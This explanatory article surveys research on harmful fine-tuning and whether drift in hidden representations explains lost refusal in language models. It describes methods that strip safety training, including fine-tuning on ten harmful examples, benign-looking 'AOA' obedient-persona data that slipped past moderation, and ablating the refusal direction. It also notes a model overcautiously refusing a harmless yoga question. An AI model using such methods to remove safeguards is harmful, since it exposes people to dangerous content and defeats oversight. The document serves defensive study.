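# Drift of harmful-prompt representations during harmful fine-tuning

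## What is harmful fine-tuning, and what are a model's hidden representations?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that leads a language model to comply with dangerous requests it used to refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for things like malware or help with fraud. Anyone who can fine-tune a model on a small set of harmful requests paired with compliant answers can usually undo this safety training. Since 2024, researchers have looked for the cause in the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes while it processes a request. On one influential account, the model stops refusing because harmful fine-tuning moves the vectors for harmful requests away from where safety training had put them, a movement called drift.

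### From the prompt to the first word of the answer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it answers by predicting one token after another. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design in which a stack of layers processes the tokens. The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, and every layer then adds to that vector twice. An attention block adds information gathered from the vectors of this token and the earlier ones. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) adds the result of a computation on this token's vector alone. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the vector $x_i^{(l)}$ of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$ changes as follows:

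$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The vector $x_i^{(l)}$ is the token's hidden representation at layer $l$. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta used in many experiments on refusal, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 50 tokens gives 1,600 hidden representations. Each layer only adds to the vector, so what an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. Changing the weights of layer 5 can therefore alter the representations at every later layer, even if fine-tuning doesn't change the weights of those later layers.

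After the last layer, the model multiplies the token's vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. So the first token of an answer comes from the vector at the last token of the prompt. Attention gives each position information only from itself and earlier positions, which makes the last position the only one that can use the whole prompt. The last token is rarely something the user typed, because chat software wraps each request in a template that ends with a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn stops and the model's begins. The last token is therefore the same whether the user wants a bread recipe or a phishing email, and any difference between the two vectors at that position must come from information the layers have taken from the request.

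Whether a model refuses depends a lot, though not entirely, on the first word of its answer, because refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had lost most of its refusals through further training and made each answer start with a fixed refusal phrase. This lowered the share of harmful prompts that drew an unsafe answer from 59.6% to 2.1%. In a version with much less safety training, the same change lowered the share only from 85.7% to 34.9%.

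### Safety training

Pretraining teaches a model to continue all kinds of text, including harmful instructions. Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant, and part of this is safety training. In the simplest version, they collect alignment data (harmful prompts paired with safe answers) and adjust the model's weights until the safe answers become likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that people prefer. The model learns to refuse harmful prompts, often with a sentence of explanation.

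A small amount of extra training data can strengthen refusal. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, on 256 extra safety examples. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing, dropped from 6.2% to zero on their benchmark. A model that has had safety training but has not yet been attacked is called the aligned model, and researchers measure drift from it.

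### How the attack works

Harmful fine-tuning applies the same procedure with the opposite answers. Given $m$ examples, each with a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions to the model), a user message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$, fine-tuning looks for the change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that makes the target answers most probable:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\, \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

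The formula is the same whether the target is safe or harmful. The attacker needs either the model's weights, which developers of open-weight models publish, or an account with a company that fine-tunes its models on customers' data. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the second case with a number $p$, the share of harmful examples in the data that a customer uploads. The customer may have included those examples on purpose or may never have checked the data.

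Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that the attack takes very little data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 330 other harmful requests from 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst rating rose from 1.8% before the attack to 88.8% after training on ten examples. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The ten-example attack took five weight updates on Llama-2 and cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Since the test requests did not overlap with the training examples, the models had become generally compliant rather than merely memorising ten bad answers.

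Many later attacks use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of training that takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$, trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and adds their product to give $W_0 + BA$. The number of columns in $B$, called the rank, can be as low as one or two, so the attacker trains a tiny fraction of the numbers that full fine-tuning would change.

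Newer models are still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had defences built to resist it. They searched for the most damaging training settings but discarded any that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Larger models were vulnerable too. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found similar results with a simpler attack, in which training on a hundred harmful examples cut refusal from over 90% of harmful prompts to almost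 none in six models from four families.

### Attacks without harmful examples

A provider that screens uploaded data might catch explicit harmful examples, so Qi and colleagues wrote ten training conversations with no harmful content. In some, the model identifies itself as "AOA", an absolutely obedient agent. In others, it declares its obedience and then carries out innocent instructions. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the data. After fine-tuning, when they addressed the models as AOA and made harmful requests, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from zero to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to 72.1% for Llama-2. The same system prompt often triggered refusals in the original models, so the obedient persona alone could not explain the increase.

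Fine-tuning can also weaken safety when nobody is attacking the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions and answers, and the share of responses given the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Guo and colleagues found a far larger effect with only 100 Alpaca examples, which raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%.

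How much safety survives ordinary fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on how the model is trained. Guo and colleagues updated all the weights at a fairly high learning rate, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the damage was not limited to safety. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left the attack success rate at 2.4%, though 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. Huang and colleagues report that training only on film-review sentences labelled by sentiment barely affects safety. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore damage safety, but much less reliably than training on harmful examples does, and an explanation of lost refusal should account for that difference too.

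### The refusal direction

The outputs show that the model no longer refuses. Finding out what changed inside it requires some idea of how refusal appears in an aligned model's hidden representations, and the best-known account comes from Arditi and colleagues.

They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and recorded the hidden representations at every layer, at each of the template tokens that follow the instruction. For each layer and position they averaged the harmful vectors, averaged the harmless ones and subtracted:

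$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. The refusal direction is the candidate that worked best on held-out prompts, meaning that removing it suppressed refusal and adding it produced refusal, with little other change in behaviour.

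Removing a direction from a representation $x$ means subtracting the component of $x$ along that direction. If $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction $r$ scaled to length one, this component is $\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$. The number $\hat{r}^{\top}x$, called the projection, measures how far $x$ extends along the direction. Arditi and colleagues subtracted this component at every layer and every token in 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests before the subtraction, but answered many of them after it. Adding $r$ at the single layer it came from made models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

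The models otherwise changed little. After a permanent edit to the weights with the same effect as the subtraction, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, compared with 79.9% before. The edit did not always make a model comply with harmful requests. On a standard set of these requests, the attack success rate for Llama-2 7B was 79.9% without a system prompt but only 22.6% with the default one.

Researchers still compute the direction in much this way. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes the difference between the vectors for prompts that a model refuses and those for prompts that it does not, using the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B and the fifth from last in Llama-3.1-8B. Other work has challenged the idea that there is only one such direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of directions can each control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a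 study of safety across languages. Also in 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, which means a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although pushing a model along any of them has much the same effect on how often it refuses. Arditi and colleagues had cautioned that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not match any concept with a simple name.

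Arditi and colleagues changed the representations and the behaviour followed, which is much stronger evidence that representations affect behaviour than a correlation between the two. Their result shows that moving representations along one direction is enough to switch refusal off. But they intervened by hand on aligned models, so it remains open whether fine-tuning switches refusal off in the same way.

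### The drift account

According to the drift account, harmful fine-tuning moves the hidden representations of harmful prompts away from their positions in the aligned model, and this movement causes the loss of refusal. Huang and colleagues call drift a "plausible reason" for the rise in harmful answers, since both grow with the share of harmful data. Asif and Amiri (2026) make a stronger claim in *RefusalGuard*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and attribute the loss of safety to movement along the directions that carry refusal.

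Harmful fine-tuning almost certainly moves some of a model's representations. If a model used to open its answer to a prompt with "Sorry" and now opens with "Sure", then either the final vector at the last prompt token has changed or the matrix that converts it into word scores has. But this movement may not be what causes the model to stop refusing. Representations might move far in directions that don't affect refusal, or the movement might accompany the damage without causing it. Guo and colleagues argue instead that the model still represents the request as harmful, and that fine-tuning disrupts a late step that would have turned this representation into a refusal. If the drift account is right, the amount of movement, suitably measured, should predict how much refusal a model loses. Restoring the original representations should also restore refusal, and holding them in place during fine-tuning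 should preserve it.

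## How is the drift of a hidden representation measured?

To measure drift, researchers run the same prompt through the aligned model and the attacked model, record the vector at the same layer and token in both, and compare the two vectors. The vectors are comparable because the attacked model started from the aligned model's weights, so each coordinate began with the same role in both. But each common measure captures only part of the movement, so one can show a large change where another shows almost none.

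### A two-dimensional example

An invented model whose vectors have only two coordinates makes the disagreements easy to follow. In the aligned model, the mean harmful prompt sits at (4, 3) and the mean harmless prompt at (0, 3). The difference between them is (4, 0), so the refusal direction, scaled to length one, is (1, 0). A prompt's projection on that direction is simply its first coordinate, and the model refuses when the projection exceeds 2. The second coordinate might carry the topic of the request, and it has no effect on refusal. Now consider three attacks:

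- Case A moves the mean harmful prompt to (1, 3) and leaves the harmless prompts where they were.
- Case B moves the mean harmful prompt to (4, 8) and also leaves the harmless prompts alone.
- Case C moves both kinds of prompt by (−3, 0), which puts the mean harmful prompt at (1, 3) and the mean harmless prompt at (−3, 3).

In cases A and C, the harmful prompt's projection falls from 4 to 1 and the model no longer refuses. In case B, the projection stays at 4 and the model still refuses.

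### Distance between the two vectors

The simplest measure is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the vectors, averaged over $n$ prompts. If $x_0(t)$ is the aligned model's vector for prompt $t$ at a given layer and token, and $x_1(t)$ is the attacked model's, then

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \lVert x_1(t) - x_0(t) \rVert_2$$

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) introduced the idea of drift, under the name "harmful embedding drift", and measured it with a distance of this kind. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) computed the average distance separately for every layer. The measure requires only two models and a set of prompts, with no theory of how the model represents refusal.

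The drawback is that the distance weights every direction equally. It is 3 in case A and 5 in case B, even though the attack in case B left refusal intact. The problem is worse in higher dimensions. A random displacement in 4,096 dimensions typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any one direction, so if refusal depends on a single direction, nearly all of a large distance could be irrelevant to it.

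### Change in projection on the refusal direction

The change in projection keeps only the movement along $\hat{r}_0$, the aligned model's refusal direction:

$$\Delta p(t) = \hat{r}_0^{\top}x_1(t) - \hat{r}_0^{\top}x_0(t) = \hat{r}_0^{\top}\big(x_1(t) - x_0(t)\big)$$

A negative change means that the prompt has moved toward the side where the model complies. The change is −3 in cases A and C and zero in case B, so it classifies all three correctly. The example guarantees this because it defines refusal by a fixed threshold on the same projection. A real attack could also change the later layers that use the vector. If the attacked model refused only when the projection was above 5, it would answer a harmful prompt that was still at (4, 3), and no measure taken at this layer would detect a change. The attacked model might also base refusal on a different direction, in which case movement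 along the old one would matter little.

The result also depends on how researchers obtain the direction, since a drop along one direction need not mean a drop along another. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful prompts with harmless ones. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) paired each of 520 harmful prompts with a refusal and with a compliant answer, then averaged the difference between the vectors at the end of the two conversations. Because both answers follow the same prompt, this direction should reflect the decision to refuse more than the harmfulness of the prompt. But every refusal had the same wording, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may not cover the variety of natural refusals.

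### Rotation of the refusal direction

Instead of projecting onto the old direction, researchers can compute a new one. They take the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts again in the attacked model, which gives $r_1$, and find its angle to the original $r_0$:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{r_0^{\top} r_1}{\lVert r_0\rVert\,\lVert r_1\rVert}$$

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked this cosine at every layer while they fine-tuned models on reasoning and dialogue data. Some papers report the angle instead. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which proposes a defence for models that write code, reports a mean rotation of 54.4° after undefended harmful fine-tuning and 20.4° with the defence. A rotation of 54.4° corresponds to a cosine of 0.58, so the old and new directions are still much more similar than two random directions, which in 4,096 dimensions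 almost always lie within a few degrees of 90°.

Rotation gives the wrong result in all three cases in the example. In case C, both means shift together, so the difference between them is still (4, 0) and the angle is zero, although the model has stopped refusing. In case A, the difference shrinks from (4, 0) to (1, 0), but the angle is again zero because it depends only on direction. In case B, the new difference is (4, 5), a rotation of 51°, but the model refuses exactly as it did before. Du and colleagues also judge drift by the absolute value of the cosine, so a direction that had reversed completely would count as unchanged, though a complete reversal seems unlikely in practice.

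$r_1$ may also not be a refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues confirmed the effect of their direction by adding and removing it, but a recomputed mean difference may not have the same effect. Even a model that refuses nothing will have some average difference between its vectors for harmful and harmless prompts, so the formula will still return an angle.

### Overlap between refusal subspaces

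If refusal depends on several directions, a single angle leaves most of them out. Asif and Amiri therefore describe refusal by $k$ perpendicular directions of length one, which they collect as the columns of a matrix $B_0$ for the aligned model and $B_1$ for the attacked one. Each matrix spans a subspace, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line or a plane. Their measure of how far the two subspaces have separated is

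$$\mathrm{Drift}(B_0, B_1) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top}B_1\rVert_*$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which here are the cosines of the $k$ angles between the subspaces. The measure is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. With $k = 1$ it equals $1 - |\cos\theta|$, so it has the same weaknesses as rotation. It stays at zero when the only change is a shift common to all prompts or a smaller gap between the classes.

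Asif and Amiri also extend the projection to several dimensions. They compute the length $\lVert B_0^{\top}x_1(t)\rVert_2$ of the part of a prompt's vector that lies in the aligned model's subspace, and divide it by the length of the whole vector to get a score they call alignment. Both numbers discard the sign. If an attack moved the harmful prompt in the example from (4, 3) to (−4, 3), neither would change, although the model would now be far on the compliant side. To find out whether the vector has come to depend on fewer of the $k$ directions, they compute an entropy over its coordinates $z_j$ in the subspace:

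$$p_j = \frac{|z_j|}{\sum_{i}|z_i|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j$$

The entropy is highest when the coordinates are equal in size and falls as one dominates. The same vector can have different entropies depending on which perpendicular directions one picks to describe the subspace.

Researchers also disagree about how to build the subspace, so reported movement of a "safety subspace" can refer to rather different things in different papers. Asif and Amiri start from work that looks for directions with a causal effect on refusal. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a study of models that screen content for safety, starts from variance instead. It stacks the centred vectors for harmful and harmless prompts, adds as many as 32 copies of the mean difference at five times its size, and keeps the directions that account for most of the variation in the combined set. The extra copies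 make the mean difference the dominant direction. The remaining directions reflect how the prompts vary, which may have as much to do with topic or phrasing as with safety.

### Separability of harmful and harmless prompts

The last group of measures tests whether a linear probe, a simple classifier, can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probe gives each vector $x$ a score $w^{\top}x + b$ and labels the prompt harmful if the score passes a threshold. Leong and colleagues used the difference between the mean vectors of harmful and harmless prompts in the aligned model as $w$. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance.

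Researchers can apply the aligned model's probe unchanged to the attacked model, or train a fresh probe on the attacked model's vectors. Doing both is useful because if the carried-over probe fails and the fresh one works, the information has moved but is still present. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports this pattern in two models after several kinds of LoRA fine-tuning, none of them an attack. The carried-over probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the cases, and fresh probes recovered most of the loss. So when a carried-over probe fails on an attacked model, as Leong and colleagues found in the upper layers of Llama-2, the failure alone doesn't show that the model no longer encodes which requests are harmful.

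A carried-over probe can also keep working when the vectors move far, because its score changes only when they move along $w$. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) applied probes from four base models to models trained from them. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC on the same kind of prompts changed by no more than 0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUC.

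A good AUC also doesn't mean that a fixed threshold still works. AUC depends only on how the prompts rank, and a shift that is the same for every prompt doesn't change the ranking. This happens in case C, and something similar happens in practice. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a threshold so that a probe flagged about 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. In the worst case, the share of benign prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in their main comparisons. If a model's own refusal works anything like a threshold, an attack could switch it off without reducing separability.

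A fresh probe has a different limitation, which is that it finds information anywhere in the vector, whether or not the model uses it. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on harmless reasoning problems, after which the models gave harmful answers about twice as often. Fresh probes still distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with 98% accuracy. Probes trained to predict whether the model would refuse fell to the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. However, the smaller aligned model refused 274 of the 300 prompts, so always guessing "refuse" was already right 91% of the time and accuracy had little room to fall.

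The table gives these measures for the two-dimensional example, assuming that prompts are normally distributed around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The AUC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $d$ is the gap between the two means along the probe's direction and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

| | Aligned | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
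| Distance moved by mean harmful prompt | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Change in its projection | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Rotation of the recomputed direction | 0° | 0° | 51° | 0° |
| AUC, carried-over probe | 0.998 | 0.76 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| AUC, fresh probe | 0.998 | 0.76 | above 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 98% | 16% | 98% | 16% |

### Why published figures are hard to compare

Even two papers that use the same formula may apply it to different vectors. Huang and colleagues measured drift in *Vaccine* on the output of each attention block, whereas Leong and colleagues used the full hidden representation. Since the full representation is a running sum, its drift at the start of layer $l$ is the sum of the changes in all earlier blocks, provided that fine-tuning leaves the initial token vectors alone:

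$$x_1^{(l)} - x_0^{(l)} = \sum_{j<l}\big(\Delta\mathrm{Attn}^{(j)} + \Delta\mathrm{MLP}^{(j)}\big)$$

Changes in different blocks can cancel out. If an attack shifts one attention output by (3, 0) and the next by (−3, 0), both outputs have moved a distance of 3, but the representation that reaches later layers may not have moved at all. Attention outputs also leave out what the MLP blocks contribute. It is reasonable to measure either attention outputs or the representation that reaches later layers, but distances from papers that make different choices may not be comparable.

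The choice of token also matters. At the last token of the prompt, both models have processed identical text and neither has begun to answer. To compare them at answer tokens, researchers must feed both models the same answer, since otherwise the vectors will differ simply because the words do. But if that answer is a refusal, the attacked model is processing text that it would probably not have written. Du and colleagues compute the refusal direction at the last prompt token, then track projections on it at the answer tokens of the training data. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt, without a chat template. Zhu and colleagues repeated their analysis at a second token position and reached the same qualitative conclusions, but few papers report such a check.

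Distances are hard to compare between layers because vectors tend to get longer with depth, so the same proportional change produces a larger distance in later layers. In the larger of their two models, Zhu and colleagues found an average displacement along the safety direction of −7.08 in layers 15 to 19 and −103.97 in the last three layers. They attribute the large values in the last layers to scale. In support of this, a training penalty that brought harmful answers back to the original level left the displacement in those layers at −104.35. Dividing the distance by the length of the aligned vector, $\lVert x_1 - x_0\rVert_2 / \lVert x_0\rVert_2$, removes most of the effect. Software can introduce a further jump at the last layer. Tsatsos notes that a widely used library returns the last layer's vector after a final normalisation step and the others before it.

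Angles don't depend on the overall length of the vectors, but a few coordinates in these vectors have very large values and can dominate the cosine. For one pair of models, Tsatsos found that the unscaled cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 (angles of 51° to 8°) across eight splits of the prompts, each with its own choice of layer. He therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before computing any angle. Angles from papers that scale their coordinates shouldn't be compared with angles from papers that don't.

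The same average can result from different changes in individual prompts. Suppose the mean projection of harmful prompts falls from 4 to 2.5 in a model that refuses above 2. The model still refuses every prompt if they all moved to 2.5, but it answers half of them if half stayed at 4 and the rest fell to 1. Positive and negative displacements can also cancel in an average. In the smaller model of Zhu and colleagues, the mean displacement over layers 20 to 26 was −0.013, while the mean absolute displacement was 0.47.

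Fine-tuning changes a model's style, format and subject matter, which can move its vectors for every kind of request. Huang and colleagues, in *Vaccine*, and Asif and Amiri measure only harmful prompts, so their figures can't separate damage to safety from general adaptation. Leong and colleagues measured harmless prompts too. A control for rotation needs other directions as well as other prompts. Tsatsos built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and found that when a base model was trained on another model's reasoning, most of them rotated about as much as the safety direction. A rotation of 30° to 35° was typical for those models.

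A control can mislead too, if researchers simply subtract the harmless movement from the harmful. In case C the result would be zero, even though the shared shift is exactly what switched refusal off. Zhu and colleagues use a ratio instead, based on centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how a set of prompts is arranged in the two models. If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are the aligned and fine-tuned vectors for the same prompts, with the mean of each set subtracted, then

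$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}, \qquad \text{ratio} = \frac{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}}{1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmless}}}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A ratio above 1 means that fine-tuning rearranged the representations of harmful prompts more than those of harmless ones. But subtracting the mean removes any shift that all harmful prompts share, so $1-\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{harmful}}$ would be zero in cases A, B and C if every harmful prompt moved by the same vector. The ratio is also unstable where little has changed. In the smaller model, it reached 2.21 in an early layer, almost as high as its peak of 2.27, but the change on harmful prompts was only 0.024 in that layer, compared with 0.181 at the peak.

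## Does the total distance moved rise with the loss of safety?

In *Vaccine*, the paper that introduced the drift account, Huang and colleagues found that the more harmful examples they added to the fine-tuning data, the further the model's vectors moved and the more unsafe answers it gave. But the rise in unsafe answers was modest, and a 2026 experiment on a newer model found a large loss of safety with almost no change in distance.

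### The 2024 experiment

Huang and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. They safety-trained it for 50 epochs on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with both safe and unsafe answers. They then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 examples, varying the harmful share from zero to 20%. The harmful examples were BeaverTails questions with unsafe answers. The rest were film-review sentences from SST2 that the model had to label "positive" or "negative". Both stages used LoRA.

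After each run, the researchers measured drift as the distance that the model's attention outputs on the alignment data had moved. They also recorded the alignment loss, the model's prediction error on those data, which rises as the safe answers become less likely. They then gave the model 500 new harmful prompts and computed a harmful score, the percentage of answers that a classifier marked unsafe.

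All three measures rose with the share of harmful data. Accuracy on the film reviews stayed between 94.2% and 94.8%, so a general breakdown of the model is an unlikely explanation. Huang and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on a second copy of Llama-2-7B without safety training, and measured its drift from the pretrained model. The harmful scores were:

| Share of harmful data | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
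|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With safety training | 48.6 | 49.8 | 52.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| Without safety training | 34.2 | 65.6 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 79.2 |

### How much safety the model had to lose

The safety-trained model gave unsafe answers to almost half of the test prompts after fine-tuning on film reviews alone. It had probably started near that level, since the figure was 50.6% at every share of harmful data when Huang and colleagues added a penalty that protects the weights most important for safety training. So the experiment mostly tests whether drift tracks a rise in unsafe answers from about half to 60%. That is a much smaller change than the near-total loss of refusal that Qi and colleagues produced in Meta's own chat version of Llama-2.

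With 500 test prompts, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 11.4-point rise across the whole range is too large to be sampling noise, but the step from 48.6 to 49.8 could easily be noise. Huang and colleagues give no error bars, but they report two scores for the model without safety training at 5% harmful data, 81.0 and 82.4, which suggests that repeated measurements differ by a point or so.

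The harmful score also doesn't measure refusal directly. One test prompt is a request for the scariest way to discipline a dog. The classifier flagged an answer that recommended a shock collar but didn't flag one that recommended praise and treats, although neither was a refusal. The score can therefore change because the model gives different advice.

Drift and behaviour were also measured on different prompts. The distances come from the alignment data, which the model had been trained on 50 times, while the harmful score comes from prompts it had never been trained on. Vectors for memorised prompts may move differently from vectors for new ones.

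### The model without safety training

The copy without safety training drifted less than the safety-trained model, but its behaviour changed far more, with its harmful score rising from 34.2 to 79.2. This initially looks like strong evidence against the drift account.

However, much of the 45-point rise came from the model giving longer answers. Before any fine-tuning, the model had a harmful score of 72.6. Training on film reviews alone cut the score to about 34 because the model learned to answer in one word. When asked how to make counterfeit money, it replied "counterfeit", which the classifier marked harmless. A few harmful examples taught the model to write full answers again, and with 2% harmful data the score was already back to 73.4.

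The result is quite different when the change in score is measured from the pretrained model, as drift is. Fine-tuning without harmful data lowered the score by 38 points, while fine-tuning with 20% harmful data raised it by only about 7 but produced more drift. The total distance doesn't show whether a model has become more dangerous or has become useless.

This comparison shows that harmful data moves the vectors for harmful prompts even in this copy, which had no safety training. So some of the movement in the safety-trained model probably comes from learning the new answers. The comparison doesn't refute the claim that drift removes safety training, because this copy had none to remove.

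### Why a shared trend doesn't establish a cause

In the introduction to *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues call drift "the cause of broken alignment after fine-tuning". When they present their measurements, however, they only "conjecture" that drift is responsible, because it follows the same trend as the harmful score. Their later survey adds a second plausible reason, which is that the model gets better at predicting harmful answers, including ones outside its training data.

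The measurements support the more cautious wording. A larger harmful share gives the model more harmful training, which should change the weights more. That would move the vectors, raise the alignment loss and make harmful answers more likely, even if the distance itself had no effect on behaviour. Another test in *Vaccine* suggests that the amount of harmful training matters as well as its share. With the share fixed at 5%, increasing the data from 500 to 2,500 examples raised the safety-trained model's harmful score from 49.6 to 61.4.

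In Huang and colleagues' account, drift raises the alignment loss, and the higher loss leads to unsafe answers. The second step is weak. In the copy without safety training, alignment loss was highest when the data contained no harmful examples, which was also when the harmful score was lowest. Huang and colleagues explain that a model which replies in single words is bad at predicting any full answer, safe or unsafe. Alignment loss and harmful score were also not closely related in models that did have safety training. Two of them, trained with weaker and stronger versions of the defence proposed in *Vaccine*, ended fine-tuning with alignment losses of 0.0437 and 0.0075 but had the same harmful score of 54.4.

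Huang and colleagues also read the timing as support for their conjecture, since drift and alignment loss began to climb at roughly the same time in a run at their default setting. The climb began at about step 1,000 for drift and step 1,500 for alignment loss. With 1,000 examples in batches of five, these steps correspond to 5 and 7.5 passes through the data, out of 20.

A delay of this kind would be likely whether or not drift was the cause. Safety training had brought the alignment loss close to zero, so the model started near a minimum, where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $s$ in a fixed direction, then for small $s$

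$$\text{drift} \approx a\,s, \qquad \text{increase in alignment loss} \approx b\,s^2$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. A fifth of the way along, drift would have reached 20% of its final value but the loss only 4% of its final increase. Drift would become visible first simply because one quantity grows linearly and the other quadratically. The curves also leave out the harmful score, so they can't show when the answers became less safe.

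### Why fine-tuning moves the vectors

*Vaccine* includes a short derivation of where drift comes from. It treats an attention module as a matrix $W$ that turns an input vector $x$ into the output $Wx$. If fine-tuning adds a matrix $\tilde{W}$, the output for the same input becomes

$$(W + \tilde{W})x = Wx + \tilde{W}x$$

and the drift is the extra term $\tilde{W}x$. This is a simplification, because real attention also involves a nonlinear step that decides how much each token draws on the others.

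A more important omission is that the input doesn't stay the same. In every layer after the first, $x$ is the result of earlier computations, which fine-tuning has also changed. If the input has already moved by $\delta$, the full change in the output is

$$(W + \tilde{W})(x + \delta) - Wx = \tilde{W}x + W\delta + \tilde{W}\delta$$

The second term, $W\delta$, is movement passed on from earlier layers, and it can easily be the largest of the three. For example, if the matrices and vectors are single numbers, with $W = 2$, $\tilde{W} = 0.1$, $x = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the terms are 0.1, 1.0 and 0.05. The derivation in *Vaccine* would then account for less than a tenth of the total. Huang and colleagues include disturbances passed from layer to layer in the formula for their defence, but not in this explanation of drift.

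Later layers inherit movement from earlier ones, so a large distance in a late layer may have started as a small change in an early one. A total summed over all layers can therefore count the same original change many times.

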